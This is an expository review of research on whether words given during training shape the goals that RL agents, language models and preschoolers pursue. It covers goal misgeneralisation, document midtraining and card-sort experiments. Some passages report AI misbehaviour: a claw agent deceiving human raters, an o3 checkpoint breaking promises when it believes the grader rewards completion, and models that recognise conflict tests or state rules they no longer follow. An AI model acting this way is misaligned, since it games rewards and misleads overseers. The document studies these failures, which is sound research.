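# Can Language Supervision Shape Which Goals a Learning System Represents?

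## The question and how it can be tested

People and machines often learn goals from rewards or examples, but the same rewards or examples can fit more than one goal. Researchers in machine learning and child psychology have asked whether language given during learning, such as labels, instructions or explanations, can determine which goal the learner adopts, and whether the effect lasts.

CoinRun, a simple video game on which researchers train artificial agents, shows the ambiguity. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a version in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. An agent that has learned "get the coin" and an agent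 that has learned "go to the end" play this version alike and collect the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random reachable places, the trained agent still coped with the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end.

Here, a goal is what a system's behaviour keeps aiming at across situations, and observers infer it from the system's choices when candidate goals conflict. Training on the original levels is ambiguous because two or more goals lead to the same behaviour and so earn the same reward. The levels with the moved coin are a conflict test, in which goals that agreed during training lead to different choices. The change from the original levels to these is a distribution shift, a difference between training situations and later ones. The agent then showed goal misgeneralisation, which is the competent pursuit, in new situations,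 of a goal that fitted training but was not the intended one.

A conflict test can distinguish two goals only if they lead to different behavior in that test. Moving the coin, for example, can't show whether an agent that goes to the end has learned to "keep moving right" or "get to the wall". Langosco and colleagues therefore made the end wall permeable, and the agent went through it and kept going right in all 114 trials. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates how much reward lies ahead, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. Two parts of the same system had learned different proxies for the coin.

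### Lost skill and bad rewards

An agent that runs into an enemy or gets stuck has a different problem, because it has lost its skill and no goal explains what it does. Langosco and colleagues measure this difference by comparing how probable a path is if it comes from an agent pursuing some reward with how probable it is if it comes from a fixed rule of action that pursues nothing. In a small grid world, they calculated a 0.9999 probability that the path was goal-directed for an agent that headed for the place where its target used to be. For an agent that had memorised one route and behaved randomly elsewhere, the probability was about 0.07. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the condition that the system must still be capable of the intended goal in the new setting. They provisionally take this to mean that quick tuning would get it to perform well there.

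A badly written reward does not explain CoinRun either. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, describe an agent that was supposed to learn from human ratings to grab a ball with a claw. It learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grabbing, and the raters rewarded it. That agent was rewarded for the wrong behaviour, whereas the CoinRun agent was rewarded only for getting the coin. One way to tell the cases apart is to score the new behaviour by the reward as written. An agent that exploits a bad reward scores high, while one that has misgeneralised scores low. The weakness of this test, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes, is that Langosco and colleagues define goal-directedness formally but do not specify how low a "low" reward must be.

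A better model of how the world works should reduce failures of skill in an agent that plans ahead. But Ngo and colleagues argue that the same improvement could make matters worse if the agent is planning towards the wrong goal.

### The ambiguity in plain notation

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) states the problem in a general form. Let R be the reward function for the true goal and R' the reward function for a proxy goal. A level is a situation the agent may face, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions.

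- A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best under R' is also best under R. Training there can never discourage the perfect pursuit of R'.
- A level is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is best under R' falls more than C short of the best achievable result under R.
- A *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift* occurs when C-distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of what comes later, with non-distinguishing levels making up the rest.

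The worrying case is when α is close to zero and β is close to one. In the original CoinRun experiment, α was zero because the coin was at the end of every training level.

The definition is one-directional because the concern is whether training ever penalises pursuing R'. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which training is ambiguous only if the two goals have the same set of best policies in every training situation.

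Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a few distinguishing levels may not solve the problem. Suppose that total rewards run from 0 to 1, and that training may stop at any policy within a small margin ε of the best. A policy that pursues R' everywhere loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, training can produce this policy, and after the shift it can fall more than βC short of the best result under R. The theorem shows only that this can happen. The share of distinguishing levels needed in practice varies with the task. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced the problem, but in one of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes, ordinary training went wrong until the share reached about 10%.

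When the data don't determine which goal a system learns, Shah and colleagues attribute the outcome to the model's built-in biases and to chance, such as the random starting values of its parameters.

### How words can enter

If reward and examples do not determine the goal, the missing information has to come from elsewhere. *Interactive Model Correction with Natural Language* describes an image classifier that identifies birds by their background, a shortcut that labelled pictures alone cannot rule out. Training in more varied situations is one remedy, but someone has to find or build them, and the reward has to be right in them too. Writing a sentence such as "get the coin" takes less work, because the trainer does not have to build any new levels.

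A learner that encounters the words "get the coin" only in levels where the coin is at the end may learn to treat the phrase as a cue for running right. The phrase then has the same ambiguity it was supposed to remove. Whether this happens presumably depends on what the learner already knows about the words and how it receives them.

Language supervision, meaning words supplied during learning, can reach a learner by several routes. In instruction-conditioned training, the learner receives an instruction and is rewarded for carrying it out or corrected when it fails. A learner may also have to predict words alongside its main task, such as an explanation of why an action succeeded. A language model can read documents that describe a goal before it sees any examples of the behaviour. A prompt can also accompany the examples. In inoculation prompting, trainers show a model unwanted behaviour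 under a prompt that asks for it, so that the behaviour appears less when the prompt is absent. Finally, the learner can produce the words itself. Children talk aloud to themselves while they work, which psychologists call private speech, and engineers have built agents that produce text as they act. The routes differ in what remains at test time. An experimenter can still withdraw or change an instruction, but a document read months earlier can affect behaviour only through the changes it made to the model.

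Language models are trained on documents and prompts in stages. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next piece of text across a vast body of writing. Midtraining continues this on ordinary documents, before the model is trained as an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on examples of the desired output. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more likely, and the reward often comes from a model that predicts human ratings. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) pretrained its models on 500 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) and midtrained them on 50 billion. It then used 2.15 million conversations for supervised fine-tuning and, in place of reinforcement learning, 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

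### The shared design

Experiments on this question commonly train a system on examples that fit more than one goal, add language about those goals, and then test the system on cases where the goals conflict. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) provides an unusually clean case. Its language models play a dispatcher who must choose one of five ships for a trading run. A dispatcher might aim at profit and take the cheapest crew, or might follow a charter of rules. During midtraining, some models were trained on documents about profit-seeking dispatchers, some on documents about charter-following ones, and a control group on unrelated text. All the models were then trained on examples in which profit and the charter favor the same ship. When the two favored different ships in testing, one model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90%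 of the time, and its counterpart trained on the profit documents made the profitable choice 92% of the time. Both models were trained on the same examples, so the difference must come from the documents.

The order of the steps can vary, and the learner can be a child or an artificial agent. A preschooler sorting a card that matches one pile by colour and another by shape faces the same kind of conflict, as does a maze agent that has learned to seek a yellow line and now finds a yellow gem and a red line. The answer can also be a matter of degree. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures how strongly agents prefer one of two objects by counting how often they choose it over the other.

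However, words can change behaviour without changing the goal. A model may aim at what its developers want or at what its grader, the automatic process that scores its answers, will reward. As long as developers and grader agree, the two aims produce identical behaviour. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained copies of the same model on documents that described opposite grader preferences. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that included no safety training. A late version broke an explicit promise 87% of the time after training on documents that described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9% of the time after training on documents that described it as rewarding honesty. On their interpretation, the documents changed the model's belief about the grader, and the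 goal showed in how closely behaviour followed that belief. Wherever documents seem to instil a goal, the model may instead have learned what somebody else will reward. Capable models also sometimes recognise a conflict test as a test. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that sided with users because they took this to be what was being tested for.

### Acting on a goal, stating it and representing it

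A conflict test shows that a learner behaves as if it had a goal. That is enough for Shah and colleagues, whose definition of misgeneralisation requires no internal representation of a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that behaviour alone can mislead. A system that consistently fails may lack the ability rather than the goal, and a system with other goals may behave well when doing so happens to serve them.

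Asking a learner about its goals can't replace testing its behaviour. When Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of the dispatcher examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the model that had read about the charter went from following it 90% of the time to 13%. In conversation it still described the rules accurately and endorsed them about as often as before, so its statements were a poor guide to what it would do.

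Evidence of a third kind comes from inside the system. A goal representation is an internal state that carries which goal is in force and that, if changed, changes what the system pursues. Merely finding goal-related information does not meet this definition, since a system may hold information that it never uses. The experimenter has to intervene. (Ngo and colleagues use a more demanding notion, on which the system also has to choose its actions by predicting whether they will lead to favoured outcomes.)

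In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) intervened on an agent that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. Eleven of the 128 channels at one layer of its network tracked the cheese's position. When the researchers replaced these channels' activity with activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the agent's most likely move at a key junction changed in 40% of mazes, compared with 11% when the replacement came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations often sent the agent to a spot the researchers chose. This control was partial, and moving the cheese itself worked better. The channels encode where the cheese is, but the agent's choice between cheese and corner seems to depend on more than that.

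For language models, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, come closer to the definition. They studied a 32-billion-parameter coding model as it worked through a list of small tasks, and found 122 attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text, whose output carries the next task. When they transplanted that output from a Python program into a C++ one, the model carried out the original operation in C++, with a mean success rate of about 87%. The 122 heads were largely sufficient for the model to do the task but not necessary. Performance stayed mostly intact when the researchers cut these heads off from the task description, and dropped sharply only when they cut off a wider set of 250. They propose that the model maintains the goal as it writes by repeatedly going back to the task in the prompt and comparing it with the progress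 so far.

### Four senses of persistence

If that account is right, a goal of this kind persists because the system can still read the words. Removing the instruction, label or prompt tests whether a goal persists without them. The dispatcher models passed this test, since their examples and test cases did not include the midtraining documents.

A goal can also persist in new situations. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that attributed a set of cheese preferences to a broader value, then trained them on the preferences themselves, and tested whether the models applied that value to choices about art and transport. This is a more demanding test than putting the same cheese in a new maze.

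Whether a goal persists after further training is a separate question, because later training can erode a goal without opposing it. *Alignment Pretraining* found that documents about AI behaviour still had an influence after supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

The hardest demand is that a goal persist against contrary evidence, when later examples or rewards favour a rival goal. The charter's goal did not, and 164 contrary examples among 8,192 were enough to override it. The same goal had persisted through general instruction training and thousands of ambiguous examples, so success in the other three senses does not guarantee success in this one. It is also unclear whether a designer should always want a goal that no contrary evidence can shift, since it would be very hard to correct if the words were wrong.

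## What agents pursue when no words are given

In CoinRun, the agent could follow either an object or a place. Langosco and colleagues also built a maze where the reward, a yellow diagonal line, appeared at a random spot, so the agent could not rely on place. Nothing in training showed whether the line's colour or its shape mattered. For the conflict test, they replaced the yellow line with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting mazes where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem.

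This agent seemed to have learned "get the yellow thing". Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to adopt the goal that is easier to learn, because that goal uses simpler features or brings reward more often. Colour is plausibly easier to learn than shape, since the agent receives colour values directly in its image and has to work out shapes from them. Later experiments complicate this explanation.

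### A preference for a colour channel

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found a flaw in the original test. The agent received a shrunken image of the maze, and the shrinking erased the red line about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time, so the agent often had no visible line to reject.

They moved the test to a five-by-five maze, drew the objects in pure colours and removed dead ends, so that the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. Training an agent now took about 40 minutes of processor time instead of 40 hours, which allowed them to train over 1,000 agents and run more than 10 million test episodes. An agent heading for one object stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time, so they treated choosing an object in 80% of tests as a full preference for it.

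The first 100 agents all learned to reach a yellow line and differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a network's starting weights and, here, its training mazes. As before, most of them strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference and still navigated well. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line over the gem. Many agents that seemed to follow colour in the red test therefore seemed to follow shape in the green one.

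Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace the difference to how the image encodes colour. The agent receives three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is strong in the red and green channels and absent from the blue one, so an agent can find a yellow line through red, green or both. They propose that agents that rely on red go to the yellow gem, that agents that rely on green go to the green line, and that which channel an agent comes to rely on is arbitrary. To test this, they trained new agents on plain black backgrounds. These agents split roughly evenly between a red and a green line, and their choice of line accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred a yellow gem to a red line.

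This account doesn't fully explain why an agent that relies on the green channel would pursue the green line over the yellow gem, since both show up in that channel. Something else has to tip the agent towards the line, and shape is the obvious candidate. Another of their experiments raises the same question. The researchers trained 100 agents on a red line against black, which left only one channel to use, and expected no misgeneralisation. When the agents were given a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued each, and the researchers could not explain why.

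The random seed alone can change the goal an agent pursues. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Anyone who examined a handful of these agents would almost certainly have missed it.

The random seed doesn't always matter this much. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers on pictures in which several cues, such as colour, shape and size, predicted the answer equally well, then tested them on pictures in which the cues conflicted. With simple drawn objects, all three kinds of network followed colour far more often than the other cues, and the results varied little across ten random starts. The researchers explain that colour is simple to describe, and that many more settings of a network's weights produce a rule based on a simple cue than one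 based on a complex cue. The red and green channels in the maze are presumably about equally simple, which may be why the choice between them could depend on the seed.

### Training on one goal and then another

The agents described so far each learned a single goal from scratch. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Brown and Young studied what happens when an agent learns a second goal after the first. Their agents move through random 8-by-8 mazes. An agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal object and loses 0.1 for each step that doesn't reach it. The episode ends after 200 steps if the agent still hasn't reached the object.

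The 12 possible goal objects were a cross, diamond, plus or ring in black, red or blue. The researchers trained one agent on each for 3 million steps. They then trained a separate copy of each agent on each of the eight red or black objects, which gave 96 two-stage agents and 108 in all. They left out blue second goals because red and blue each occupy one channel and so should behave alike. For testing, they added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, which brought the total to 24 objects. They tested each agent on all 276 pairs of these objects, in 100 mazes per pair.

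The training rewards don't specify how an agent should choose between two unfamiliar objects, so its choices could have been erratic. To test this, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. The difference between two scores gives the probability that the agent reaches one object before the other. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the more frequent choice in the rest. The predictions were correct in 89.73% of cases. This average comes from a larger set of about 298 agents, some of which had trained with a distracting object in the maze, and it leaves out pairs where the agent's choices were nearly even. The result shows that an agent's preferences mostly fit on a single scale. But because the scores average over mazes, they can hide the influence of layout. Mini and colleagues found that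 their network went to the cheese in some mazes but ignored it and went to the corner in others.

Brown and Young then averaged the scores of all objects that share a feature, such as "red" or "cross", to see how much an agent values that feature. On average, shape carried over to new objects more strongly than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black, which is also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. The agent trained on a red cross fit this pattern, going for crosses much more than for red things, but the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds.

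Values learned in the first stage also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favoured blue things and diamonds, though neither earned a reward in the second stage. Across the two-stage agents, a feature that appeared only in the first goal had a much higher final value than in comparable agents that had never trained on it.

When the two goals shared a feature, valuing that feature already made an agent learn less about the new goal's other feature. An agent that had learned to reach a red diamond and then trained on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Reversing the training order could therefore change the final preferences considerably. When the goals shared no features, Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order.

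### The latent policy gradient method

To explain these patterns, Brown and Young simulate training with a model that has only ten latent variables in place of the network's 4.8 million parameters. These variables determine a value for each colour and shape, and an object's value v is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. If the object is alone in the maze, the modelled probability that the agent reaches it is 1/(1 + e^(−v)). The simulation repeatedly adjusts the latent variables in the direction that most increases the expected reward, called the policy gradient. A bonus for randomness, with weight τ, stops v from rising once it reaches 1/τ.

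Each feature also has a strength, which determines how quickly its value grows. If features do not affect each other, the amount that one of the goal's features gains during a stage is

gain = (1/τ − v₀) × (strength of the feature) / (sum of the goal's two strengths),

where v₀ is the value that the goal object already has when the stage begins. The first factor is the value still missing, and the strengths decide how the two features share it.

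Suppose an agent trains on a red diamond and then on a red cross, with τ = 1 and all values starting at zero. The strengths are 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 9 for cross, close to those that Brown and Young fitted. In the first stage, the value of the red diamond rises from 0 to 1. Red gains 4.5/8, or 0.56, and diamond gains 0.44. The red cross then starts the second stage at 0.56 because it is red, which leaves 0.44 to gain. Red gains a third of that and cross gains two thirds, or 0.29. If the agent had trained on the red cross from the start, cross would have gained 0.67.

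| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.67 |

The example reproduces the main findings. Diamond keeps its value of 0.44 through the second stage because nothing in that stage lowers it. Cross gains little because red already accounts for most of the reward. Training order also determines which shape the agent prefers. In a choice between a blue diamond and a blue cross, the second agent in the table leans towards the diamond and the third towards the cross. The second agent even values the red diamond, at 1.15, above the red cross it was last trained to reach. Cross's small gain resembles blocking in animal conditioning, where an animal that has learned that a tone signals food learns little about a light that later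 accompanies the tone.

The full model also allows training on one feature to raise or lower the value of another, and its starting values are slightly negative. It has 57 fitted numbers, shared by all 298 agents, and it predicts the preferred object in 87.7% of the clear choices. A version that uses only the last training stage predicts 77.3%, so the first goal matters. But a version that includes both goals and leaves out their order reaches 87.1%. Order made somewhat more difference, though still a modest one, when the researchers fitted the model on one-stage agents and used it to predict two-stage agents. In these mazes, what an agent has trained on matters much more than which goal came first.

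Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found something similar inside networks trained to report both an easy feature and a hard one. The easy feature accounted for much more of the internal activity, even when the network reported both perfectly. Teaching the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. These results show how strongly a network represents a feature, which need not match how much the feature affects the network's choices.

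Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, which is a weakness of their experiment. The averages are probably reliable because they cover many agents, but a difference between two particular agents could be partly due to the kind of luck that Ramanauskas and Şimşek found.

### Why colour wins in one maze and shape in another

The two sets of maze results conflict less than they seem to, because the strength of an agent's preference depends on which colour and which shape are tested. Brown and Young's fitted strengths are 8.9 for cross and 6.1 each for plus and ring, but only 3.5 for diamond, which is below blue at 4.8 and red at 4.5. If their maze had offered only diamonds as shapes, they might well have reported that agents prefer colour. Langosco and colleagues tested one colour against one shape, a thin line that often vanished from the image.

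Other differences could matter too. Yellow shares one colour channel with red and another with green, so an agent trained on yellow can treat a red or green object as a partial match. Red and blue share no channel. The two groups also used different networks, and Lampinen and colleagues report that changing the architecture can shift or even reverse a bias towards one feature. Nobody has yet run one group's objects through the other group's network, so the papers do not show which difference is responsible.

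Earlier work on the biases of image networks gives limited support to Brown and Young's result, although they say the two agree. Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, found that a network trained on a large collection of labelled photographs matched objects by shape rather than colour 68% of the time, but the size of this bias varied greatly between networks that differed only in their seed. Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks*, concluded that such networks have no built-in preference for shape, because networks that did equally well on ordinary images could differ widely on images with reversed brightness. When Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made colour and shape equally good predictors of the answer, the trained networks represented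 colour more strongly. Colour was also easier to read from the same networks before training.

That last finding suggests that, other things being equal, a learner picks up the feature that its network and input make easiest to extract, rather than always favouring colour or always favouring shape. Researchers call such a feature salient.

### What words would have to change

If salience and earlier learning decide the goal, then words can affect it only by changing one of them. Words can make one of the competing features more salient, or they can teach the learner to value a feature before the ambiguous training begins, so that the learner has less left to learn from reward. The order of stages added little to Brown and Young's predictions, so the early training in the second route may also need to be strong. This is a prediction, since neither maze study used words.

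When the goals conflict in some training levels, trainers can make better use of those levels without any words. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that agents were less likely to misgeneralise when the training method favoured levels with high regret, where the agent falls far short of the best possible result.

The prediction also implies that some words will have no effect. If the agent heard "line" only with yellow lines, it could not learn from the word whether shape or colour matters, just as "get the coin" is ambiguous in CoinRun. Feinman and Lake (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, trained a small image network to name objects using more informative labels, each of which went with one shape while colour and texture varied. Before training, the network matched new objects by shape 38% of the time and by colour 42%. After six examples of each of eight names,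 it matched objects by shape 75% of the time, even when the shapes were new. Names that went with colour produced a colour bias instead, and needed fewer examples.

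## Preschoolers who hear labels while sorting and matching

Unlike Feinman and Lake's network, which had to learn what its names meant, most three-year-olds already know words such as "red" and "truck". An experimenter can therefore give a child a goal in one sentence, let the child act on it for a few minutes, and then change the goal with another sentence. Psychologists do this in the Dimensional Change Card Sort, a standard test of flexible thinking in preschoolers.

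In *Helping children apply their knowledge to their behavior on a dimension-switching task*, Kirkham, Cruess and Diamond (2003) used two boxes, one with a picture of a red truck above it and the other with a picture of a blue star. Children sort cards that show either a blue truck or a red star. A blue truck goes with the blue star if colour matters and with the red truck if shape matters, so the right box for each card depends on which rule applies. The experimenter first explains the colour game, in which blue things go in one box and red things in the other. Once the child has sorted six cards in a row correctly, the experimenter announces the shape game and says where trucks and stars go. Three-year-olds can usually point to the right box for trucks, but when they get a blue truck, many of them put it with the blue star. The same thing happens when the shape game comes first.

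In the first game, where nothing competed with the experimenter's words, 96% of the children sorted every card by the feature the experimenter had named. They had briefly practiced, with corrections, on cards that could match a box in only one way, such as red grapes. After that, the experimenter never told them whether they had sorted a card correctly. Children have trouble when they have been acting on one goal and hear words for another.

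### Four versions of the game

Kirkham and colleagues tested 67 three-year-olds and 52 four-year-olds, each on one of four versions. They counted a child as having switched if the child correctly sorted at least five of the six cards in the second game.

| Version | Procedure | Three-year-olds who switched |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The experimenter names the relevant feature ("Here's a truck") and the child puts the card face down in a box | 42% of 19 |
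| Label | The child names the feature instead | 78% of 18 |
| Sleeve | The experimenter slips the card into an envelope before the child sorts it | 57% of 14 |
| Face-up | The sorted cards stay visible in the boxes | 25% of 16 |

Among four-year-olds, 92% switched in the standard version but only 57% did in the face-up version, where the blue trucks from the first game lay in view below the blue star. The sleeve version hid the card but also required the child to remember it. Three-year-olds' result in that version did not differ reliably from their result in any other version.

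The label version differed from the standard version only in that the child, rather than the experimenter, said "truck" just before the child sorted a truck. For the first card of the shape game the experimenter asked "What shape is this one?", and after that only "What's this one?" A child who was still thinking about colour could have answered "blue", but the three-year-olds kept naming the shape. Kirkham and colleagues conclude that naming the shape drew the children's attention to it and helped them stop attending to colour. The groups were small, and the result depends on 14 children switching in the label group and 8 in the standard group.

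Miller and Marcovitch (2011), in *Toddlers Benefit from Labeling on an Executive Function Search Task*, found a similar advantage for speaking over hearing in 153 younger children, aged about 33 months. A star was hidden in one of five boxes on a screen, and after a child had found it in the same box six times, it was moved to another. Children made the fewest errors when they had to name the picture on the new box themselves, more when the experimenter named it, and the most when nobody did. Hearing a label may be enough for four-year-olds. Kirkham and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Deák and Bauer in which an experimenter's labels helped children of that age sort things into categories.

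### Knowing the rule and using it

Before each card, the experimenter either repeated the rules or asked the child where things went in the current game. Only seven children in the study ever answered one of these questions wrongly. Many of those who answered correctly then put the next card in the wrong box. This looks like the gap between words and action in the dispatcher model, which still produced text endorsing its charter after its actions had stopped following it.

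But answering the question is easier than sorting. "Where do the trucks go?" mentions only shape, and only one box has a truck above it, so a child can answer by looking. Kirkham and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe an experiment in which Munakata and Yerys (2001) asked where the *blue trucks* go. Three-year-olds then answered incorrectly too, consistent with how they sorted. So at least part of the gap between children's answers and their sorting arises because the sorting contains a conflict that the original question leaves out. An experimenter has to put the same conflict into the question to find out whether children can state a goal that they fail to act on.

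Children also judge other people's sorting by the first game's goal. In another experiment that Kirkham and colleagues describe, three-year-olds watched a puppet sort the cards. They corrected it when it switched to the new rule and approved when it kept to the old one. The children had no movement of their own to hold back, so the mistake isn't just a motor habit.

### Labels that help and labels that hurt

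Not every experiment has found that labelling helps. Miller and Marcovitch cite a 2008 card-sort labelling study by Müller, Zelazo, Lurye and Liebermann as evidence against Kirkham and colleagues' 2003 result. The broadest evidence comes from *A meta-analysis of the Dimensional Change Card Sort* (Doebel and Zelazo, 2015), which combines 69 reports and 426 experimental conditions. Children tended to switch more often when the experimenter prompted them to label the cards than when the experimenter supplied the labels. This makes the 2003 result less likely to be a fluke, although conditions from different studies can differ in other ways too.

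The meta-analysis also found that children switched more often the more the new game's feature stood out. Labelling may therefore be one of several ways to make a feature stand out, which is the first of the two routes by which words might affect a goal.

If labels work by making a feature salient, they should also be able to do harm by making the wrong feature salient. *The Role of Language in the Development of Cognitive Flexibility* (Lazar, 2013) describes such a case, found by Yerys and Munakata (2006). Some three-year-olds heard the usual explanation of the first game, such as "In the shape game, trucks go here, and flowers go here". Others heard only that this was "the sorting game" and that "these go here and these go here". The children who heard the vaguer explanation were better at switching to the next game. Three-year-olds also had less trouble switching when the first game used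 odd shapes or shades of colour with made-up names.

These results are compatible with Kirkham and colleagues' because the labels named different things. In Kirkham and colleagues' label version, the children named the feature they needed to sort by next, whereas Yerys and Munakata's informative labels named the feature the children would later have to stop sorting by. Yerys and Munakata suggest that the familiar words strengthened the first rule, which made it harder to stop using.

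Ambiguity may also have played a part. The first game has only two kinds of card, so "blue things go here" and "this picture goes here" sort the cards identically. Without the word "colour", a child can't tell which rule the game is about and may settle on neither very firmly. This is a conjecture, since nobody tested those children on cards that the two rules would sort differently.

Whether labels help may depend on a child's age. In the Flexible Item Selection Task, a child sees three pictures and the experimenter points to two that match in one way, such as size. The child then has to find two that match in another way. A 2007 study by Jacques and colleagues found that four-year-olds did better when the experimenter named the first match ("they are both the same size"). Lazar ran the same comparison with 55 children who had just turned three, and they did worse with the labels, averaging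 6.1 correct out of 15, compared with 7.9 when they heard the vaguer phrase "the same in one way". Pointing at random would score 5, so with labels they did little better than guessing. Four-year-olds may take the word "size" as a sign of what to avoid, while three-year-olds may keep thinking about size. However, Lazar tested no four-year-olds, so this age difference comes from comparing two separate studies.

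### Why three-year-olds stay with the first rule

*Age Three* (2024) lists six theories of why three-year-olds keep using the old rule. Three of them make clear predictions about labels.

Kirkham and colleagues think that a child who has been sorting a blue truck by colour finds it hard to see it as a truck because the child's attention stays on the colour. They call this *attentional inertia*. If they are right, children should switch easily when the old colours no longer appear, and they do when they sort red and blue pictures by colour and then yellow flowers and green cars by shape. Diamond, Carlson and Beck (2005) found that children managed the switch about six months earlier when the cards kept colour and shape apart instead of combining them in one object. Even adults, who understand the rules, respond more slowly just after a switch.

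One objection is that three-year-olds fail to switch even after sorting only one card in the first game, which hardly seems enough to build up inertia. Kirkham and colleagues reply that one trial can create a bias. If so, more trials should create a stronger bias, and four-year-olds do make more errors after sorting more cards by the first rule.

Zelazo and Frye's theory, by contrast, is about the structure of the rules. A three-year-old can use a pair of rules such as "red here, blue there" but can't yet place two such pairs under a higher rule, "if this is the colour game, use the first pair, and if it is the shape game, use the second". Children use language to build the higher rule, and labelling could help by making them stop and reflect. On this theory, three-year-olds should fail at any game with two incompatible pairs of rules. But in an experiment by Brooks and colleagues (2003),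 described by Kirkham and colleagues, children put aeroplanes with an aeroplane and dogs with a dog, and then played a "silly" game with the boxes reversed. This game has the same nested structure, and 99% of the three-year-olds managed it. Unlike a switch from colour to shape, it let them go on attending to the same feature.

The third theory, from Munakata, is that two memories compete. Sorting by colour leaves a habit, and the child has to keep the new rule active enough to overcome it. This fits both of the findings by Munakata and Yerys. A weakly active rule can be enough to answer the easy question about trucks but not the harder one about blue trucks, and vague words in the first game should leave a weaker habit. Kirkham and colleagues object that the experimenter reminds the child of the rule throughout the second game, so forgetting can't be the problem. They argue that a memory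 theory could explain the results only by becoming a theory of attention. The two accounts do seem close, since in both the new words have to overcome a pull from the old feature. Lazar points out that the memory account also doesn't explain why labels for the first match help at age four.

### A model that connects words to features

Buss and Spencer's dynamic field model (2014) is a computer simulation of this contest. *Empirical Tests of a Brain-Based Model of Executive Function Development* (Perone, Plebanek and colleagues, 2019) explains that one part of the model, representing areas towards the back of the brain, has fields of simulated neurons that respond to colours, shapes and positions. When the model sorts a blue card to the left, activity peaks at "blue, left" and leaves a memory trace that makes the same response easier next time. Another part, representing the frontal cortex,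 has one unit for the word "colour" and one for the word "shape". An instruction activates one of these units, which suppresses the other and boosts the field for its feature.

After a round of sorting by colour, the colour field holds strong traces. When the instruction changes, the "shape" unit has to boost the shape field enough to overcome them. Let a be the activity of the "shape" unit, w the strength of its connection to the shape field, and m the pull of the old traces. Leaving aside how these quantities change from moment to moment, the model switches when

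a × w > m.

If m and a are both 1, the model keeps sorting by colour when w is 0.8, like a typical three-year-old, and switches when w is 1.2, like a typical four-year-old. Buss and Spencer attribute the improvement with age to stronger connections, which children build by learning which words go with which features. A child whose w is still 0.8 can also switch if something raises a to 1.5. Vague words in the first game would presumably help by lowering m.

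The simulations have reproduced at least 15 effects from the card-sorting literature. Modellers knew many of those results in advance, so predicting the results of experiments that nobody has run yet is a harder test.

### Learning about colour without hearing the word

Perone, Plebanek and colleagues tested three such predictions on 54 three-year-olds, 18 in each experiment. Before the card sort, each child played a memory game, turning over cards to find matching pairs of "buggles". These are simple figures that differ in hue and in how tall or squat they are. The game was meant to strengthen the feature the child would later have to switch to.

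| Memory game | Words in the memory game | Switch in the card sort | Children who switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five clearly different shapes, played twice | "The same shape" | Colour to shape | 13 of 18 |
| Five colours similar to those in the card sort | "The same" | Shape to colour | 14 of 18 |
| Five colours unlike those in the card sort | "The same" | Shape to colour | 14 of 18 |

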